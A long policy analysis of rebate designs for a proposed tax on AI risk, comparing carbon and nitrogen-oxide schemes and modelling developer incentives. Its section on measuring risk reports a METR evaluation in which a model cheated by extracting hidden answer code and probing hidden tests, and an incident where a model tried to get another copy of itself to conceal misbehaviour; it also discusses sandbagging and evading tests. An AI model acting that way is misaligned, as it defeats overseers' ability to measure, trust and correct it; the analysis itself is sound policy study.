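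A developer would lose money by running pointless training jobs to collect the rebate. In the relocation test, training cost $2 billion a year, so a $288 million rebate returns about 14 cents per dollar of training and the developer would lose the other 86. Officials should worry more about developers that report inference as training or claim for operations their chips never performed. Bornstein and Bedi consider it generous to assume that Nvidia's H100 chip runs at half its rated speed, so a developer paid on rated speed could claim for at least twice the work it did.

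| Measure | Does it keep training at home? | Does it cancel the tax? | Can a developer inflate it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens served | Only if the law also requires domestic training | Yes, under a tax on tokens | Yes, once a token costs less than the rebate |
| Revenue | Only if the law also requires domestic training | Yes, under a tax on revenue | Yes, through circular sales |
| Value added | Not if the developer rents its computing | Yes, under a tax on value added | Partly, by shifting profits |
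| Domestic training compute | Yes | Yes, under a compute tax; under a risk tax, it weakens the reward for smaller runs | Not by running useless jobs, but possibly by misreporting |
| Models released | Only if the law also requires domestic training | Yes, under a flat charge per release | Yes, very cheaply |

For ordinary training, domestic compute seems the best of the five outputs, provided the tax is on measured risk and the rebate stays well below the cost of the compute. Using compute strengthens the earlier case against output rebates for the most advanced training, because the rebate would directly subsidize scale. For inference, where the aim is to keep customers and servers from moving, revenue from services that run on domestic servers is probably good enough, if officials exclude resale and sales between related companies.

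### Free allowances for AI computing

Bornstein and Bedi's paper comes closest to a worked-out design. They want to reduce the energy AI uses and help small companies compete with large ones, rather than reduce the danger of the models. Companies above a set level of computing would need allowances for the power they use to run their models. A company could sell spare allowances or save them for later years, and it would face a heavy penalty if it used more power than its allowances covered.

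They expect that companies would relocate if they had to buy the allowances, and call this "AI leakage". They offer no evidence of how much there would be. To prevent it, they would give allowances away using the formula for steel, with FLOPs in place of tonnes:

**free allowances = FLOPs used × benchmark watts per FLOP × assistance factor**

Their main result is a proof that companies would use fewer FLOPs under the scheme. In their model, *x* is the amount of computing a company uses in a year. More computing improves its models, but each unit costs *a*. The company's losses from imperfect models are 1/*x*ᵏ, where *k* sets how quickly those losses shrink as computing grows. Without any policy, it adds computing until the gain from one more unit equals the cost:

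***k*/*x*ᵏ⁺¹ = *a***

Now suppose the company's allowances cover a fixed amount of computing, and it can buy or sell the right to one unit of computing at a price *b*. Each unit it uses is one it can't sell, so the cost of using it rises to *a* + *b*:

***k*/*x*ᵏ⁺¹ = *a* + *b***

With *k* = 1 and *a* = *b* = 0.01, the company uses 10 units without the policy and 7.07 with it. The proof is correct, but it treats the allowances as fixed. Under the allocation formula, the allowances rise with every FLOP the company uses.

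Bornstein and Bedi don't analyse that case. The following derivation extends their model and isn't a result from their paper. Let φ be the amount of computing covered by the free allowances a company earns for each unit it uses. It equals the benchmark times the assistance factor, divided by the company's own watts per FLOP. Using one more unit still takes allowances worth *b*, but it now earns allowances worth *b*φ, so the company stops where:

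***k*/*x*ᵏ⁺¹ = *a* + *b*(1 − φ)**

| Allocation | Cost of one more unit of computing | Computing used |
|---|---|---|
| No policy | 0.010 | 10 |
| Fixed allowances | 0.020 | 7.07 |
| Allowances rise with use, φ = 0.9 | 0.011 | 9.5 |
| Allowances rise with use, φ = 1 | 0.010 | 10 |
| Allowances rise with use, φ = 1.2 | 0.008 | 11.2 |

When φ is 1, the company gets back exactly as many allowances as it uses, so the scheme doesn't affect how much computing it does. When φ is 1.2 because its chips need a sixth less power per FLOP than the benchmark, it earns more allowances than it needs on every unit of computing and does more computing than it would with no policy. When φ is 2, another unit of computing would be free, and the model sets no upper limit on how much the company does.

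Delaying the allocation makes little difference. Bornstein and Bedi mention the EU's practice of using a two-year average of output. Under that practice, a unit used this year would earn half its allowances in each of the next two years. A company with a φ of 1 that discounts future money at 8% a year would value those allowances at about 89% of immediate ones, and would use 9.5 units.

The scheme still rewards efficient hardware. A company's allocation doesn't depend on its own watts per FLOP, so if it switches to chips that need 10% less power, it can sell the allowances it saves. But at φ = 1, the policy adds no reward for answering the same question with fewer FLOPs, because the company's allocation shrinks along with the allowances it needs.

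This is awkward because Bornstein and Bedi's example of good behaviour is DeepSeek, the Chinese developer that responded to export controls on chips by training and running models at much lower cost. One of the methods they praise, mixture-of-experts, activates only part of a model for each token. This saves FLOPs, so it would also reduce DeepSeek's allocation.

They also expect the benchmark to fall each year as companies become more efficient, and they expect the lower benchmark to reduce total computing. It wouldn't reduce computing if chips improved at the same rate, because φ would stay the same. If the benchmark started 10% below the industry average, companies would together lack a tenth of the allowances they needed. Using less computing wouldn't close the gap, since their allocation would fall in proportion. They could close it only by using less power per FLOP.

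So the scheme can't fully deliver both of its promised benefits. Fixed allowances reduce computing but, like the fixed grant discussed earlier, don't pay a company to keep its next unit of work in the country. Allowances that rise with use do, but they remove some or all of the company's reason to compute less.

The proposal would do little about dangerous training in any case, because it covers only inference. Bornstein and Bedi fear that capping all computing would damage research. Yet by their estimates, OpenAI uses roughly 10²⁷ FLOPs a year to answer queries, and the computing needed to train one leading model is approaching that amount. A tax on risk should not exclude training.

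### The UK's ratio for data centres

The UK faced the same choice when it extended its discount on the Climate Change Levy to data centres in July 2014. Only co-location centres qualified. Their operators got 90% off the levy on electricity, later 92%, by joining a Climate Change Agreement that required them to meet an efficiency target.

Other industries in the scheme measured energy per unit of product, such as a tonne of cement or a can of baked beans. According to techUK's *Climate Change Agreement for Data Centres* (2014), no such measure was possible for digital services. techUK, the trade association that negotiated the agreement, settled instead on power usage effectiveness (PUE). PUE is the total energy a site uses divided by the energy that reaches its computers. At a PUE of 2, cooling and other overheads use as much energy as the computers.

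The choice was reasonable for these companies because the operator runs the building and the cooling, while its customers choose the servers and how to use them. According to ITPro's *UK data centres blitz climate change targets*, techUK defended PUE as the "least worst" metric for such a business.

Nobody had a better unit ready. In March 2014, an international taskforce endorsed a measure of the useful work a data centre does per unit of energy (Alsop, 2014, *Global leaders from industry and government reach agreement for measuring data centre*). But each organisation could define useful work for itself, so a retailer might count sales. That may help the retailer track its own progress, but a government can't use the measure to set one target for a hundred data centres.

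PUE treats the energy going into the computers as if it were the output. The table shows what this misses, using invented figures in gigawatt-hours a year.

| | Computers | Cooling and other overheads | Total | PUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10 | 10 | 20 | 2.00 |
| Operator improves the cooling | 10 | 7 | 17 | 1.70 |
| Customers install servers that do the same work with less energy | 8 | 10 | 18 | 2.25 |
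| Customers add servers that sit mostly idle | 15 | 12 | 27 | 1.80 |

Better cooling improves the ratio, as it should. But more efficient servers make the ratio worse even though total energy use falls by a tenth, and idle servers improve it even though total energy use rises by 35%.

techUK knew that the ratio depended on how full a site was. It told operators of new sites that they needn't wait for customers before applying, because the PUE would fall as the building filled. The reverse happened to operators that lost customers. techUK's *Climate Change Agreement (CCA) for Data Centres*, its report on the first target, attributed essentially all the failures to sites doing less computing while their other energy use stayed about the same.

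The sector's target was to reduce PUE by 15% from its 2011 level by 2020, with interim targets. An operator could group several sites into one "target unit", so that an efficient site could offset an inefficient one.

| Year | Required improvement | Official result | Target units that missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 0.95% | 6.54% | 9 of 36 |
| 2016 | 8.15% | 10.24% | 27 of 54 |
| 2018 | 13.52% | 16.72% | 48 of 88 |

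The industry therefore passed its 2020 target two years early, while more than half of the target units missed their own targets. The 2014 result means little because it covers at most about four months after each site joined.

The 2016 result depended on how it was calculated. techUK's *Climate Change Agreement (CCA) for Data Centres* (2017) shows that the sector's PUE fell from 1.946 to 1.797, a drop of 7.7%, which would have missed the target. The official figure of 10.24% compares each target unit's energy use with what it would have used at its old PUE and its current level of computing. The gap between the two figures implies that computing grew fastest at sites that started with high PUEs. New buildings would produce that pattern as they filled up, even if nobody improved the cooling.

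Over the same period, the computers' energy use rose by 21.5% and the sites' emissions by 11%. A relief scheme for a mobile industry is meant to allow some growth, so these increases don't show that the agreement failed. But a better PUE is evidently a poor guide to total energy use. ITPro nevertheless described the 2018 target as a reduction in "power usage".

Missing the target was also cheap. Operators that failed could keep their relief by paying for each excess tonne of carbon dioxide. In 2016 they all did, paying £988,236 in total, while the relief from the levy and another carbon charge was worth about £22.6 million a year to the sector. In 2018 all 48 target units that missed paid to stay in the scheme, according to Data Centre Review's *UK data centres exceed energy efficiency target two years early* (2019).

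Some outsiders thought the industry could have done much more. Booth and Wu (2020), in *UK Data Centres*, called the 2016 ratio of 1.80 "still far above where it should be", since the British climate is cool enough to avoid mechanical cooling for most of the year. (Booth runs a consultancy that advises data centres on energy.)

It is unclear whether the agreement caused even the measured improvement. techUK claims that agreements of this kind have saved more energy than conventional policies would have, but the earlier comparison of British factories suggests the opposite. The Environment Agency's *Climate change agreements* (2025), the official report on all the industries in the scheme, does not separate the scheme's effect from other causes.

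The government has since agreed a new target with the data centres, an improvement of 14.5% on 2022 levels by the end of 2030. techUK had proposed this figure in response to an earlier one, and its *Data Centres Climate Change Agreement Target Periods 7* (2025) welcomed it as a win for the sector. That is a reason to suspect the target is too easy, but it may not be. If it still applies to PUE, a site at 1.5 that had to make the full 14.5% improvement would need to reach about 1.28, cutting its energy overhead by more than 40%. From 2026 each site also has its own target, so an operator can no longer use a good site's results to make up for a bad one's.

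An AI rebate could copy the scheme's metering rules. Operators had to install permanent meters on the energy going to their computers, and existing sites needed 12 months of data to join. techUK found that surprisingly few had kept cumulative records before. A government could require a year of audited records of training compute before it paid any rebate. This would also give it figures from before the policy began, which Sweden lacked when it cut its electricity tax for data centres.

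The rule for mixed sites is a worse model. If more than 70% of a site's energy went to eligible work, all its energy qualified for relief. This saved paperwork in an industry where most sites did only one thing, but AI data centres may switch between training and inference from one week to the next. Under the same rule, a site that used 71% of its energy for training could also collect the training rebate on the other 29%.

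## Measuring risk and setting the benchmark

A rebate with a fixed benchmark preserves the incentive to make models safer only if the tax falls when a developer does so. Carbon taxes meet this condition easily, because a plant that burns less coal emits less carbon dioxide, and regulators can confirm the reduction from its fuel records. A tax on AI risk would have to rely on a proxy for risk, which developers might lower without lowering the risk itself.

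Suppose the tax is $10 per unit of measured risk, and the $3 safety measure from the earlier example lowers both true and measured risk from 1.0 to 0.6. Suppose also that the developer could get the same score for $1 by training its model on questions like those in the official test, without changing the true risk. It would spend the $1, save $4 in tax and skip the safety measure, because its score would already have fallen. Changing the size of the rebate wouldn't prevent this.

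According to Faivre and Cen, a corrective tax should be based on something that officials can verify from records, that closely tracks the harm and that the taxpayer can still reduce. Training compute, test results, audited safeguards and incident records each fall short on at least one of these criteria.

### Compute, tests, safeguards and incidents

Training compute is the easiest of the four to verify, because auditors can compare a developer's reports with its chip purchases, electricity meters and cloud invoices. But it rewards only smaller training runs, so a developer that spends $20 million on safeguards owes as much as before, or slightly more if the safeguards involve extra training. Faivre and Cen warn that size thresholds give firms a reason to restructure around the cutoff, for example by stopping a run just below it.

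Test results reflect the danger more directly. If the developer gives them access, testers can check whether a model can break into a computer network, or measure how often it deceives its users. The developer could lower the score by making the model less dangerous, but also by training it to do badly on the test. A model may also behave differently because it recognises the test. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and observed it reasoning about the evaluation environment.

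A tax on visible misbehaviour could also reward concealment. METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's faults were fairly obvious and that OpenAI had reported them. It said it might worry more if future models showed far fewer faults, because they might have learned to evade detection. It also praised OpenAI for not training against the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, since such training could teach a model to hide its intentions. A tax on every sign of deception would give developers a reason to train models this way.

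Lowering the tax for each audited safeguard rewards work that may reduce risk directly, such as filtering dangerous requests, monitoring users and protecting the model from theft. However, confirming that a filter exists is much easier than confirming that it works. A developer could install one that blocks the questions on the auditor's list but lets through the same questions in different words.

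Incident records measure harm that has already happened, so a developer can't improve them by preparing for a test. But the worst accidents are too rare to show up in them. In the report's first example, safeguards cut the chance of a disastrous accident from 1 in 1,000 releases to 1 in 10,000. After ten releases, the careless developer would have a 99% chance of a clean record, compared with 99.9% for the careful one. The careless developer would need about 3,000 releases to reach a 95% chance of at least one accident.

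Smaller incidents are more common, but officials often learn of them only because the developer looked for and reported them. OpenAI told METR about internal incidents, including attempts by a model to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. OpenAI would have had a reason to monitor less closely if each report had increased its tax. To discourage concealment, a government could penalise hidden incidents more heavily than reported ones, but if officials discovered only one in five hidden incidents, the penalty would have to exceed five times the tax on a reported one.

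| Measure | What lowers the tax | Who can verify it | How a developer could lower it without reducing risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Smaller training runs | Auditors with chip, power and cloud records | Use a more efficient training method |
| Test results | Less dangerous ability or better behaviour under test | Independent testers with access to the model | Train for the test or hide abilities |
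| Audited safeguards | More or stronger protections | Auditors, but only skilled attackers can tell whether they work | Install protections that satisfy a checklist |
| Incident records | Fewer known incidents | Officials, who depend on the developer's own monitoring | Look less hard or report less |

### How METR's scoring changed its result

Even when testers are honest, the tax bill can vary widely depending on how they score the test. A model's time horizon is the length of software task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. When METR tried to estimate the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, the model often cheated. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer, and in others it used its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests.

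METR normally counts cheating as failure. It also calculated the result with cheating attempts discarded and with them counted as successes. The last two columns of the table apply two invented taxes to METR's estimates.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval | Tax at $1 million per hour | Tax at $10 million per doubling above one hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | $11.3 million | $35 million |
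| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | $71 million | $61 million |
| Success | Over 270 hours | Not given | Over $270 million | Over $81 million |

Under the hourly tax, the choice of scoring rule alone changes the bill by a factor of about 24. A tax on doublings reduces that to about 2.3. Taxing doublings may be a sensible way to handle noisy scores, but only if harm also grows with each doubling rather than with each hour, and nobody has shown that it does.

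METR did not consider any of the three estimates robust. Discarding the cheating attempts left it with no data for several of the most informative long tasks, and it considers measurements as high as 270 hours well beyond what its tasks can reliably support. It also believes that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats. It relied partly on other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI and on the long-term trend to conclude that the model's software and research skills were not significantly beyond the state of the art. An expert can weigh evidence this way, but a tax office that did so would probably have to defend every bill in court.

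The time horizon measures capability, not risk. METR's testing focused on what the model could do rather than whether its aims were safe, and a long time horizon might be harmless in a model that only a few supervised engineers can use. A tax based on the time horizon could even be lower for a less trustworthy model. Counting cheating as failure shortens the estimated horizon, so a model that cheats more would be taxed less.

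A better tax base would combine a model's dangerous abilities with the strength of its safeguards. Testers might give a model 50 points for its dangerous abilities with the safeguards switched off. If they attacked the safeguards and got through in 20% of attempts, the developer would owe tax on 10 points. Halving the testers' success rate would halve the tax, so the developer would have a reason to make safeguards that work. Developers should get no credit for safeguards on a model that anyone can download, because users could remove them. Compute would still be useful for deciding which models need testing.

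This would require more access and independence than testers usually have. OpenAI gave METR both the final model and a "railfree" version, but under a confidentiality agreement that required METR to get OpenAI's approval before publishing its report. METR says it didn't change its conclusions as a result, but acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked any that relied on non-public information. It also warns the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. Canada's rules for carbon reports are stricter. The firms that verify them need accreditation under an international standard, according to the Canada Gazette (2023), and the rules specify when someone must visit the site.

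### How the EU and Canada set their benchmarks

With a measure of risk in place, the government can choose the benchmark. Carbon systems base their benchmarks on how much domestic producers emit.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1412* (2026) sets the values of the EU's 54 benchmarks for 2026 to 2030. For each product, officials average the emission intensity of the cleanest 10% of plants in 2021 and 2022. They compare this with the original benchmark from 2007–08, work out the yearly decline and extend it to 2027–28. The total cut to the benchmark over the 20 years must be between 6% and 50%.

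The benchmark for grey cement clinker, the main ingredient of ordinary cement, started at 0.766 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of clinker. By 2021–22 the cleanest plants averaged 0.689, a fall of 0.0055 a year. Twenty years at that pace lowers the benchmark by 0.110, to 0.656.

For some products, the limits on the cut keep the benchmark from matching the average of the cleanest plants. The benchmark for hot metal, the molten iron from a blast furnace, is 1.248 tonnes, while even the cleanest tenth of plants averaged 1.360. The minimum cut applied although the best plants had not improved enough to match it, so the benchmark is stricter than their average, even though the European Commission (2026) says that benchmarks reward the most efficient plants. For newsprint, the cleanest mills averaged only 0.018 tonnes, but the 50% limit on the cut kept the benchmark at 0.149, about eight times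 as high.

Even these values may not last until 2030. The Commission proposed raising the benchmarks for heat and fuel, which apply where no product benchmark does, when the regulation was only weeks old. The heat benchmark was already more than four times the average of the cleanest tenth. The European Parliament's *EU Emissions Trading System* (2026) describes the proposal as a response to concerns from industry and says it would use about 80 million allowances.

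Canada's federal system instead sets most of its output-based standards at 80%, 90% or 95% of the industry's production-weighted average emission intensity, with the higher percentages for industries at greater risk of leakage. Since 2023 most standards have fallen by 2% a year, while those for cement, steel and a few other very exposed industries have fallen by 1% a year. The Government of Canada's *Output-Based Pricing System Regulations* (2019) were last amended in April 2025.

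If an industry averaged 1 tonne of carbon dioxide per tonne of product, a 90% standard would have fallen to about 0.83 tonnes by 2026. A plant that still emits 1 tonne pays for 0.17 tonnes, or about C$16 per tonne of product at the 2026 price of C$95. A plant that emits 0.7 tonnes earns credits worth about C$12.

The credits will be worth less than companies could once have expected. In 2023 Canada planned to raise the carbon price to C$170 by 2030, but the path it published in May 2026 reaches only C$115, as ICAP's *Canada publishes new carbon price trajectory* (2026) reports. Companies that invested based on the old path will save about a third less than they expected in 2030 for each tonne they cut. A developer deciding whether to build a costly safety system would face the same uncertainty about the future rate of a tax on AI risk.

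IETA's *Canada's OBPS at a Glance* (2025) counts only 41 facilities in the federal system, which applies where a province or territory has no adequate system of its own, but the federal standards draw on data from large plants across the country. AI has only a few leading developers, so the safest tenth would be less than one company, and an average would mostly reflect the largest of them. Canada created its newer standards only for activities with at least three facilities above a minimum size. Old data would also be a problem. The EU's benchmarks for 2030 rest on data from 2021 and 2022, and AI data that old would describe models that developers had long since replaced.

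Neither system takes foreign emissions into account. The $4.80 rebate calculated earlier does, and it implies a benchmark of 0.48. If domestic developers averaged 0.8, a benchmark set at that average would give an $8 rebate, which is too high. The government could still use the domestic average, since it is easier to measure than foreign risk, and multiply it by an assistance factor of 0.6 to get 0.48.

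### Benchmarks based on a firm's own record

Basing a developer's rebate on its own past risk intensity weakens its incentive to reduce risk, though a government may be tempted to do this where there are too few developers for a meaningful average. Suppose each year's rebate equals 80% of the tax due on the developer's risk intensity the year before. In the first year, the $3 safety measure saves $4 in tax. From the second year on, the rebate also falls, from $8 to $4.80, which cancels most of that saving, so the developer doesn't buy the measure.

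This benchmark works like the 80% discount discussed earlier, but with a year's delay. A developer that discounts future money at 8% a year keeps only about $2.59 of the $10 reward for each unit of risk it removes.

Some Canadian standards use a single facility's record. A facility that starts a new activity and has no data for the reference years begins with a standard based on projections, then recalculates it from actual emissions after three years. Recalculating once does less harm than recalculating every year, but it still gives the owner a reason to delay cutting emissions. Under a similar rule for AI, a developer that put off the $3 measure for three years would lose $1 per unit each year, or $3 in total. Its rebate would then be $8 instead of $4.80, a gain of $3.20 per unit every year after that.

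A government could base each developer's rebate on its record from a year before anyone expected the tax, so that the developer could improve without lowering its rebate. But developers that had been careless would receive the largest rebates, and new ones would have no record.

A fixed record can also give developers an extra reward for improving. *Intensity-Based Rebating of Emission Pricing Revenues* (Böhringer, Fischer and Rivers, 2022) analyses a rebate paid per unit of output that grows as a firm reduces its emission intensity. The rebate is meant for cases where politics has kept the carbon price below the harm from emissions. If the tax on AI risk were only $6 per unit and the harm were $10, the safety measure would save the developer $2.40 in tax, less than its $3 cost. A rebate that grew by $4 for each unit of improvement would add $1.60, bringing the total gain to $4, so the developer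 would buy the measure.

In simulations of the US economy, rebates that rewarded improvement cut emissions in the targeted industries two to three times as much as an ordinary output rebate at the same carbon price. The version paid per unit of output also protected production about as well as the ordinary rebate. This advantage disappears if the tax already covers the full harm. With a $10 tax and a $4 bonus, for example, a developer would spend $5 to prevent $4 of harm. Rewarding improvement also requires knowing how risky each firm was to begin with, which is much harder to establish for AI than for carbon.

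### Separate benchmarks for riskier products

A government might give riskier kinds of AI their own, more generous benchmarks, so that every developer gets a similar share of its tax back. That would remove much of developers' reason to switch to safer kinds.

Suppose a developer can sell either a general model with a risk intensity of 1.5 or a restricted version, without detailed information about pathogens, with a risk intensity of 0.5. The restricted version would earn $4 less per unit of output. The table shows the tax after the rebate, again with a tax rate of $10 per unit of risk. The separate benchmarks are 1.2 for general models and 0.4 for restricted ones.

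| | General model | Restricted model | Saving from switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax without a rebate | $15 | $5 | $10 |
| One benchmark of 0.8 | $7 | −$3 | $10 |
| Separate benchmarks | $3 | $1 | $2 |

The developer gains $6 per unit by switching to the safer model if both models share one benchmark, but loses $2 if they have separate benchmarks. With separate benchmarks, it therefore keeps selling the more dangerous model, even though switching would prevent $10 of harm.

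The EU's steel benchmarks weaken the incentive to switch to a cleaner process, because the cleaner process receives fewer free allowances. The benchmark is 1.248 tonnes of CO2 per tonne of hot metal, but only 0.142 per tonne of ordinary steel from electric-arc furnaces, which mostly melt scrap. If a tonne of hot metal is treated as a tonne of steel, a company that switched from making hot metal to using an electric-arc furnace might cut its emissions from 1.360 to 0.130 tonnes per tonne of steel. At €80 a tonne of CO2, it would save about €98 on emissions but lose free allowances worth about €88.

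Canada's rules likewise divide the output of a power plant that burns several fossil fuels into electricity from gas, liquid fuel and solid fuel. Regulators can then set more generous standards for dirtier fuels, but under such standards a plant that replaced coal with gas would lose some of its relief.

The EU has removed some of these obstacles. The hot metal benchmark now also covers direct reduction, a way of making iron from ore without a blast furnace, so a company that switches keeps its allowances. The Commission leaves direct reduction plants out when it calculates the average, so their lower emissions don't reduce the benchmark for this period. It also extended the cement clinker benchmarks to alternative binders and the hydrogen benchmark to hydrogen made by splitting water with electricity.

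Two AI models should share a benchmark if customers could use one in place of the other. A coding assistant and a system that reads medical scans could have separate benchmarks, because no hospital would replace its scan reader with a coding assistant. Two coding assistants should share a benchmark even if only one of them can break into networks.

### Sweden's refunded charge on nitrogen oxides

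Sweden has run an output-based rebate since 1992, and its benchmark adjusts automatically. It charges large boilers and other combustion plants for each kilogram they emit of nitrogen oxides, gases that contribute to acid rain and smog. The charge was 40 kronor at first and rose to 50 in 2008. The government keeps less than 1% of the money for administration and returns the rest to the same plants in proportion to the useful energy they produce.

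In 1992 the plants emitted about 0.41 kilograms per megawatt-hour on average, so the refund was about 16 kronor per megawatt-hour. For each megawatt-hour, a plant that emitted 0.30 kilograms paid 12 kronor and gained 4 after the refund, while one that emitted 0.60 paid 24 and lost 8.

The amount of nitrogen oxides a boiler emits depends heavily on its temperature and air supply, so officials can't calculate it reliably from fuel use. Plants had to measure it continuously, and a plant without working equipment paid based on a deliberately high assumed emission rate. A tax on AI risk could similarly charge a developer that refused to give testers access at the highest score of any comparable model. To pay less, the developer would have to prove that its own model was safer.

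By 2000, emissions per megawatt-hour had fallen by about 40%, to roughly 0.25 kilograms. Total emissions fell much less because the plants produced more energy, which an output rebate encourages.

It is uncertain how much of the improvement the charge caused. Many plants also faced emission limits in their local permits, and there was no similar group of large Swedish boilers outside the charge to compare them with. The timing suggests that the effect was large. According to the OECD, the share of plants with equipment to reduce nitrogen oxides rose from 7% in 1992 to 62% in 1993. Höglund Isaksson (2005) found that plants had made many of the cuts at little or no expense. The meters, which showed operators how to adjust their boilers, may therefore explain part of the improvement. If so, compulsory testing might improve AI safety even with a low tax.

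Sweden's formula would work less well with a few large developers. When a plant cuts its emissions, it pays less into the fund, so there is less money to refund to everyone, including itself. A firm with a share *s* of the industry's output therefore keeps only part of the tax it saves:

**reward for removing one unit of risk = τ(1 − *s*)**

For one boiler among hundreds, *s* is close to zero. But under a tax of $10 per unit of risk, an AI developer with 40% of output would gain only $6 for each unit it cut. The $3 safety measure is worth buying only if the gain is at least $7.50 per unit, so any developer with more than a quarter of output would skip it. Setting the benchmark in advance avoids this problem, though the government may then pay out more or less than it collects.

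### Refunds for safety spending

A government could avoid defining output by refunding the tax in proportion to what developers spend on safety. According to Böhringer and colleagues, Hagem, Hoel and Sterner (2020) analysed such a scheme for emission charges and compared it with output-based refunds. Norway has used a version for nitrogen oxides since 2008. Firms pay into a business-run fund instead of paying the tax, and the fund helps pay for equipment to cut emissions.

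If the government refunds a share σ of safety spending, a developer with the cost function used earlier keeps reducing risk until:

**−*c*′(*r*) = τ ÷ (1 − σ)**

A 40% refund therefore makes a $6 tax as strong an incentive as a $10 tax. The $3 safety measure costs the developer $1.80 after the refund and saves $2.40 in tax, so the developer buys it. The refund could be useful if a government can't raise the tax to match the harm.

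The refund covers only spending that the developer can invoice. Suppose the developer could remove the same 0.4 units of risk by paying $3.50 for a new monitoring system or by withholding a dangerous feature, which would cost $2.20 in lost sales. The refund lowers its cost for the monitoring system to $2.10, so it chooses that option, even though it is the more expensive one before the refund. Delaying a release or training a smaller model would also earn no refund, though either might be the most effective precaution available.

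Officials would also have to define safety spending, which may be as hard as defining output. The same researchers and chips often serve several purposes. Training a model to follow instructions, for example, can make it both safer and easier to sell, and developers would have an incentive to classify that work as safety spending.

The refund also does little to prevent relocation. With the $6 tax and the 40% refund, the developer in the earlier example would owe $3.60 in tax and spend a net $1.80 on the safety measure, so its unit cost would rise by $5.40. It couldn't raise its price by more than $5 without losing its customers, so it would still move abroad. A refund large enough to return the whole $3.60 would pay $1.20 for every dollar of safety spending, so the developer could profit from useless projects.

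Such refunds seem best suited to a short list of services that developers buy from independent firms, such as outside testing and security audits. An invoice from an unrelated company is easier to check than how a developer divides its own payroll. The government could also cap the refund well below the full price.

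## How leading developers could capture the rebate

Most of the money from a rebate on AI would go to a few companies, because they do most of the work. This is a problem only if a developer collects more than it takes to keep its work in the country, or if the rebate weakens its reason to make models safer. The largest developers could cause both problems through size alone. They could also shape the rules in their favour or threaten to leave.

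### Refunds shared by output

Under a refund like Sweden's for nitrogen oxides, a developer's reward for safety shrinks as its market share grows. To see why, suppose developer *i* produces *q*ᵢ units at risk intensity *r*ᵢ, the whole industry produces *Q*, and the tax is τ per unit of risk. The developer's net payment is:

***T*ᵢ = τ*r*ᵢ*q*ᵢ − (*q*ᵢ/*Q*) × τΣ*r*ⱼ*q*ⱼ**

The first term is the developer's tax, and the second is its share of the fund that all developers pay into. If its risk intensity rises by one unit, its tax rises by τ*q*ᵢ. The fund grows by the same amount, and the developer gets back a share of that increase equal to its market share, *s* = *q*ᵢ/*Q*. One more unit of risk intensity therefore costs it only τ(1 − *s*) per unit of output, the formula given earlier. The table applies this formula to the $3 safety measure in an invented industry of four developers.

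| Market share | Reward for removing one unit of risk | Saving from the measure, per unit of output | Does the developer buy it at $3? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | $6 | $2.40 | No |
| 30% | $7 | $2.80 | No |
| 20% | $8 | $3.20 | Yes |
| 10% | $9 | $3.60 | Yes |

The industry's average risk intensity ends up at 0.88. With a fixed benchmark, all four developers would buy the measure and the average would be 0.6.

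The output-weighted average reward is τ(1 − Σ*s*²). The sum of squared market shares is the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which competition authorities use to measure concentration. The index is 0.30 in this example, so the average reward is $7 instead of $10. If the two smaller developers merged, the index would rise to 0.34, and the merged company would also skip the measure.

Any calculation of the index for AI would be disputed, because the industry has no agreed unit of output and therefore no agreed market shares. A developer that gives away most of its services has a larger share of tokens than of revenue. Annualised revenue is also a poor guide, because it is usually a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve. A developer that earned $12 billion over the year but $2 billion in December could report $24 billion. A government should treat such unaudited figures as rough indications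 at best, and ask every developer for audited sales over the same 12 months.

In Fischer's 2003 paper on market power, a monopolist has no reason to cut emissions because it gets all its tax back. Two identical firms each effectively face half the tax, so the government would have to double the rate to restore the full incentive. If the firms choose their emission rates before their output, the incentive rises slightly, to 9/16 of the tax, because each firm is also competing for a larger share of the refund.

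A higher rate works less well when firms differ in size. The tax would have to be $16.67 per unit of risk to give the 40% developer a reward of $10. The 10% developer's reward would then be $15, and it might spend that much to prevent $10 of harm. The paper's published version (2011) finds that in a market with two unequal firms, sharing the refund by output leads to higher output, emissions and overall costs than a fixed rebate.

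Sweden largely avoids the problem. Fischer reports that no producer had more than about 2% of the refund pool, because several industries share it. An AI scheme could dilute the leaders' shares by adding banks, drug companies and others that train their own models, but it would then pay rebates to companies with no reason to move and need a unit of output that suited every industry. The leaders' large market shares also mean that results from other studies of rebates should be applied to AI with care. Böhringer and colleagues, for example, model firms that take market prices as given, which is hard to assume of a developer with 40% of sales.

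Market power can also be a reason to pay a refund. Gersbach and Requate (2004), in *Emission taxes and optimal refunding schemes*, found that refunds based on market share do harm under perfect competition but can produce the best possible outcome when firms have market power. Such firms hold back output, and a refund can counteract this, as in the study of US cement makers.

Suppose an extra unit of AI output does $6 of harm and replaces no output abroad, while market power keeps its price $2 above the cost of making it. The government should then charge $6 and refund $2 to offset the markup. The scheme can pay for itself only if the harm exceeds the markup. If the markup were $7, the refund would have to be larger than the tax.

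Gersbach and Requate's result applies to firms of equal size, but AI developers differ widely in size. When firms invest in cleaner technology in advance and can still cut pollution later, the refund also has to depend on each firm's share of that investment, not only on its market share. Much AI safety research is investment of this kind, so officials would again have to decide which spending counts as safety.

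### Training costs that don't grow with sales

A developer trains a model once and can then sell it to any number of customers. Suppose two developers carry out similar training runs and each owes $1 billion in tax. One sells 1,000 units of AI services and the other sells 100. If the government returns the $2 billion in proportion to output, the larger developer receives 1,000/1,100 of it, or $1.818 billion, and the smaller one receives $182 million. Net of tax, the larger developer gains $818 million and the smaller one loses the same amount, although their training was equally dangerous.

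Most of the larger developer's refund gives it no reason to do more at home. It receives an average of $1.8 million for each unit it sells, but selling one more would add only about $165,000, because its share of the fund would rise from 1,000/1,100 to 1,001/1,101. The smaller developer would gain about $1.65 million from one more unit, ten times as much, but it first has to survive an $818 million loss.

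If the smaller developer stopped training models and resold its rival's instead, the larger one would pay $1 billion and get all of it back. The larger developer would lose its subsidy but gain a full exemption, and it would no longer have a financial reason to make training safer.

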